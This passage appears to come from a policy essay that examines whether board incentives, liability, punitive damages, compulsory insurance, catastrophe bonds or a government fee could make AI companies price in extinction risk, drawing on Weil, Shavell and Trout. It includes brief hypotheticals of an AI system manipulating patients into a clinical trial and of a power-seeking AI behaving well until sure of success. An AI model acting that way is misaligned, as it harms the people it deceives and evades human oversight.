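OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model in September 2026 after it performed poorly in safety tests. That decision presumably cost it revenue, but a board that cared only about market value might have done the same to avoid lawsuits. Outsiders have little other evidence of the board's motives. OpenAI filed confidentially for a share sale in June, and Altman later signalled that the sale would not go ahead, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*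 (2026). Because the filing is confidential, the public cannot compare its risk factors with Anthropic's.

### Directors would die too

Directors who risk human extinction also risk their own lives, which may restrain them whatever the share price does. Unlike the owner of a polluting factory, who can live somewhere else, they cannot move away from the harm. A director who believed a project had a one-in-three chance of killing her and her children would be very unlikely to approve it for a bonus.

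A director's fear restrains her much less if she thinks a rival will probably create the same danger anyway. She may even believe that going ahead improves her chances of survival, because her company is more careful than the rival. Amodei has estimated the risk at 10% or more and still runs a company that builds powerful AI, so wanting to survive does not always lead people to stop.

Wanting to survive also gives her no reason to consider other people's survival. If AI offers her great wealth or a cure for a disease she has, she might accept a risk that most people would refuse. Governments regulate flying even though airline pilots can die in a crash too.

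Even directors who wanted above all to live could underestimate a danger. Suppose ten companies consider the same project, which is so dangerous that no director who understood it would approve it. If each board has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the danger, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead and exposes everyone to the risk, including the directors who refused. The chance would be lower if the boards shared some of their information and errors, as they probably would.

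## Whether liability and insurance could put extinction into the price

Because strangers can sue, even a board that cares only about the share price has a reason to avoid harming them. Suppose a chemical plant has a 1% chance of a leak that would do $500 million of damage to the town beside it. If the plant's owners expect to pay for the damage, the risk lowers the company's market value by about $5 million, so the board will spend up to that much to remove it.

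Lawsuits cannot make a company's market value reflect the risk of human extinction. A company can't pay more than it has, and after extinction nobody would be left to bring a suit, hear the case or pay damages.

### Damages beyond a company's means

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied people and companies whose assets are worth less than the harm they might cause. Someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 in damages behaves as if she might owe $30,000, because that is all she can lose. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and spend too little on its safety.

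The table applies this to a $1.5 trillion company that creates a one-in-1,000 chance of each disaster. It values each death at $10 million and assumes that courts would award that much.

| Disaster | Total harm | Expected harm | Fall in market value | Part of the harm in the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | $10 billion | $10 million | $10 million | All |
| 1 million deaths | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $1.5 billion | 15% |
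| Human extinction | $80,000 trillion | $80 trillion | $1.5 billion | 0.002% |

The fall in the last row comes entirely from lost dividends. Real awards would also be lower than the table assumes. Damages for a death generally leave out what life was worth to the person who died, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024).

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Anthropic, then valued at about $60 billion, might have gone bankrupt. It could now probably raise the money by selling a small stake, but a far larger disaster would still ruin it. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States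 $16 trillion. It proposes that AI companies share whatever damages the responsible company can't pay, which would give them a reason to watch one another, but this would help only if someone survived to claim the money.

### Charging for a disaster that hasn't happened

A court can't punish a company after human extinction, but it could punish one for risking it. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil proposes that courts do so when an AI system causes a smaller accident that reveals the same danger. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It struggles to recruit patients honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. Weil would have the company compensate them and pay punitive damages, because a system that would deceive people might have done something far worse.

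Suppose releasing the system created a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and a court valued extinction at $1,000 trillion. The expected loss would be $1 billion. If only one in a hundred such releases caused an accident that people could sue over, the court would have to charge an extra $100 billion per accident for the average charge to equal $1 billion. Without the charge, the same risk would lower the market value of a $1.5 trillion company by only $1.5 million.

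A value of $1,000 trillion is low, since it comes to $125,000 for each person alive. At $10 million per person, the liability for every accident would have to include an extra $8 trillion.

In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for the punitive damages that one plaintiff should receive:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ / *C*ₜ) × (*E*ₚ / *E*ₐ)

*N* is the expected harm that no court could make the company pay for, here $1 billion. *C*ₚ is the plaintiff's own loss, and *C*ₜ is the total harm the company should have expected from accidents that people can sue over. Suppose the drug trial has a 1% chance of injuring 500 patients, each of whom would lose $100,000. Their losses would total $50 million, so *C*ₜ is $500,000. Each patient's loss is a fifth of *C*ₜ, so each receives a fifth of *N*, or $200 million, and together they receive the full $100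 billion.

The last fraction measures how far precautions against this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of extinction, compared with precautions against other injuries. It equals 1 in the drug trial example but would often be lower. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) reports that seven families sued AI developers in November 2025, alleging that the developers' chatbots had caused psychosis and encouraged suicide. Making a chatbot better at recognizing distress might not make it less likely to cause extinction, so Weil's formula could add little to the damages in such cases.

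Weil suggests that courts could estimate *C*ₜ from the harm a system has actually done. That would be a serious mistake in this example, because the actual harm is $50 million, a hundred times the expected harm. The patients would receive $1 billion in total instead of $100 billion. Since the company would pay this only one time in a hundred, the average charge would fall to $10 million.

### If the accidents don't come first

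Weil's scheme depends on smaller accidents being much more common than catastrophes. He estimates that if there were 1,000 smaller accidents for every catastrophe, courts could charge for harms up to 1,000 times the largest sum a company could pay or insure. Ten per catastrophe would be too few for the most extreme risks.

In the drug trial example, there are 10,000 accidents for every extinction. If the company can pay at most $1.5 trillion per accident, the charges can cover an extinction loss of up to $15,000 trillion. That is enough if extinction is valued at $1,000 trillion but not at $80,000 trillion. With only ten accidents per extinction, the limit would be $15 trillion, less than the estimated cost of Covid-19 to the United States.

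Liability can influence companies even if no accident happens, as long as they expect accidents. But a power-seeking AI system might behave well until it was sure to succeed, which would leave companies no earlier accidents to expect. Weil accepts this and says that if such warnings turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve AI systems before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does with drugs.

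Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings without making extinction less likely. If a developer halved the number of these accidents, the formula would double the charge for each remaining one, so the developer would save only on ordinary compensation. This stops working once the charge exceeds what the company is worth. If the developer cut the chance of an accident to one in 10,000, the charge for an accident should be $10 trillion, but the company could pay only $1.5 trillion. Its average charge would fall from $1 billion to $150 million, although the risk of extinction had not changed.

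Even a charge that is far too small can change a decision when the profits are also small. The project that raises payouts by 2% and the extinction risk by one percentage point adds $14.7 billion to the company's value. A board that cared only about market value would refuse the project if it thought the chance of a warning accident that cost shareholders everything was above about 1%. For a project that doubled payouts at the same extinction risk, the threshold would be nearly 50%.

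### What courts could estimate, and what they may award

A jury would need an estimate of how likely extinction was. Weil proposes using tests of the AI system to estimate the chance that it is capable of causing a particular catastrophe and the chance that it would attempt one if it were. If each chance is one in 1,000, the risk is one in a million. The jury should judge what the developer ought to have known at the time of release, ignoring the accident that happened later.

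Expert witnesses would disagree wildly. Weil told AXRP that this matters less than it seems, because companies respond to the damages they expect, and juries' errors will average out unless they are biased in one direction. But bankruptcy lowers the amount a company can expect to pay. Suppose the right charge is $1 trillion, and juries are equally likely to award $100 billion or $1.9 trillion. The average award is correct, but a company worth $1.5 trillion can't pay the larger award in full, so it pays only $800 billion on average. Trout's earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), doubts that such a noisy signal would make developers much more careful.

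American courts could not award these sums today. Punitive damages generally require malice or recklessness, which are much worse than ordinary carelessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. The drug trial patients would receive 2,000 times their compensation. Weil thinks judges are unlikely to change these rules on their own. A. Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued in 1998 that punitive damages should make up for cases where an injurer escapes liability, but courts did not adopt their approach. A legislature could remove the requirement of recklessness, but the constitutional limits would remain.

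Victims of an AI accident might struggle even to get ordinary compensation. A plaintiff who sues for negligence must usually identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take, which is difficult when nobody knows how to make these systems safe. Weil would prefer strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The same rule applies to people who blast rock with dynamite. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would apply it to catastrophes caused by the most advanced AI. Strict liability would help the survivors of a disaster, but it isn't enough to deal with extinction, which would leave nobody to sue.

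As Shavell pointed out, strict liability also gives a company that can't pay in full less reason to be careful than a negligence rule does. The company owes damages for any harm it causes, however careful it was, so care only makes a payment less likely. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes proper care owes nothing, so even one with modest assets has a strong reason to be careful.

### Insurance that someone must buy

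Insurance could make a company pay before any disaster, because premiums are due every year. But a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has little reason to buy full cover. If the person with $30,000 insured herself for $100,000, seven-tenths of her premium would pay for damages she would otherwise never bear. Companies also have no reason to insure against damages they will never owe, and Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, say that insurance probably won't work without liability.

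Governments could make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for drivers. A company has a reason to take the right amount of care if its insurer can see how careful it is and charges accordingly. Shavell shows that when the insurer can't see this, compulsory insurance may make the company less careful. A utility with $200 million that must carry $1 billion of cover might stop paying for better staff training, since the insurer would bear the cost of an accident. Without the policy, the utility would risk losing its own $200 million.

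Compulsory insurance would still leave extinction out of the price. Suppose an AI company must carry $20 billion of cover, and each year there is a 1% chance of a disaster with survivors and a 1% chance of extinction. A fair annual premium would be about $200 million for the survivable disaster and zero for extinction, because the insurer would never have to pay an extinction claim. If a law required insurance against extinction, competing insurers would sell it for little more than their administrative costs.

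Trout agrees that nobody can commercially insure against extinction, but argues that precautions against smaller catastrophes should also reduce the risk of the largest ones. He recommends requiring the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer they own together. He would not let a company meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns. (Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research.) His argument is plausible for dangers such as stolen models, where better security would prevent both small and large disasters. It is much weaker for an AI system that causes no losses until it can cause extinction.

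Catastrophe bonds could raise more money than insurers have. Investors put cash in a trust, and the AI company pays them interest. If a specified disaster happens, the cash goes towards the damages. Otherwise the investors get it back. AI Frontiers argues that such bonds could also press developers to adopt tougher safety standards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) is more cautious, pointing out that the cover is expensive because investors must put up all the cash in advance, and that the bonds can't replace setting standards and auditing companies. As with corporate bonds, fear of extinction would not widen the gap between their interest rate and the government's.

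### The market in 2026

Insurers have mostly been withdrawing from AI risks. Hindustan Times reports that Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy terms for American insurers, released a template in 2026 that excludes damage by generative AI from many claims. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage. Some start-ups now sell AI cover, but they are tiny compared with the risk.

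Existing policies would not pay for most catastrophes because, according to Trout, they almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. All American property and casualty insurers together had a surplus of about $1.1 trillion beyond what they expected to need for claims. At $10 million per death, 110,000 deaths would exhaust it, leaving nothing for other disasters such as hurricanes.

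According to CBS News, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that after a catastrophic AI incident, "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate," might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the harm. Shareholders may then have to bear the damages themselves, up to the full value of their shares. An uninsured company therefore still has a reason to avoid accidents it could afford to pay for, but no insurer inspects its safety measures or raises its premium when it takes a larger risk.

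### A fee while everyone is alive

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that the government should act as insurer of last resort and charge AI companies according to the risks they create. The paper acknowledges that the government couldn't pay after extinction any more than a private insurer could. But a private insurer bases its premium on the claims it expects to pay, whereas a government could base its fee on the number of people who might die. The fee would in effect be a tax on risk. A company would pay it whether or not anything went wrong, so it would lower the company's market value even if no accident came first as a warning.

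The table shows how much of the harm each tool could bring into the price of a $1.5 trillion company.

| Danger | Damages afterwards | Punitive damages after a smaller accident | $20 billion of compulsory insurance | Government fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | Nearly all | Unnecessary | Nearly all | Unnecessary |
| 1 million deaths | Up to 15% | More, if smaller accidents are common | 0.2% | All, if the estimate is right |
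| Extinction, with earlier accidents | None | All of a very small risk, little of a large one | None directly | All, if the estimate is right |
| Extinction without warning | None | None | None | All, if the estimate is right |

At the official value of a life, the fee would be $80 billion for a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. For the project that adds one percentage point to the risk, it would be $800 trillion, more than 500 times what the company is worth. Nobody could pay that, so the fee would have the same effect as a ban, and a government might as well call it a ban.

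For smaller risks, the fee would leave the board a real choice, but only if someone could measure the risk very precisely. The 2% rise in payouts is worth $30 billion if humanity survives, and the fee would exceed that if the project added more than about a 1 in 2.7 million chance of extinction. An official who estimated the added risk at 1 in a million would therefore stop the project, while one who estimated it at 1 in 10 million would let it through.
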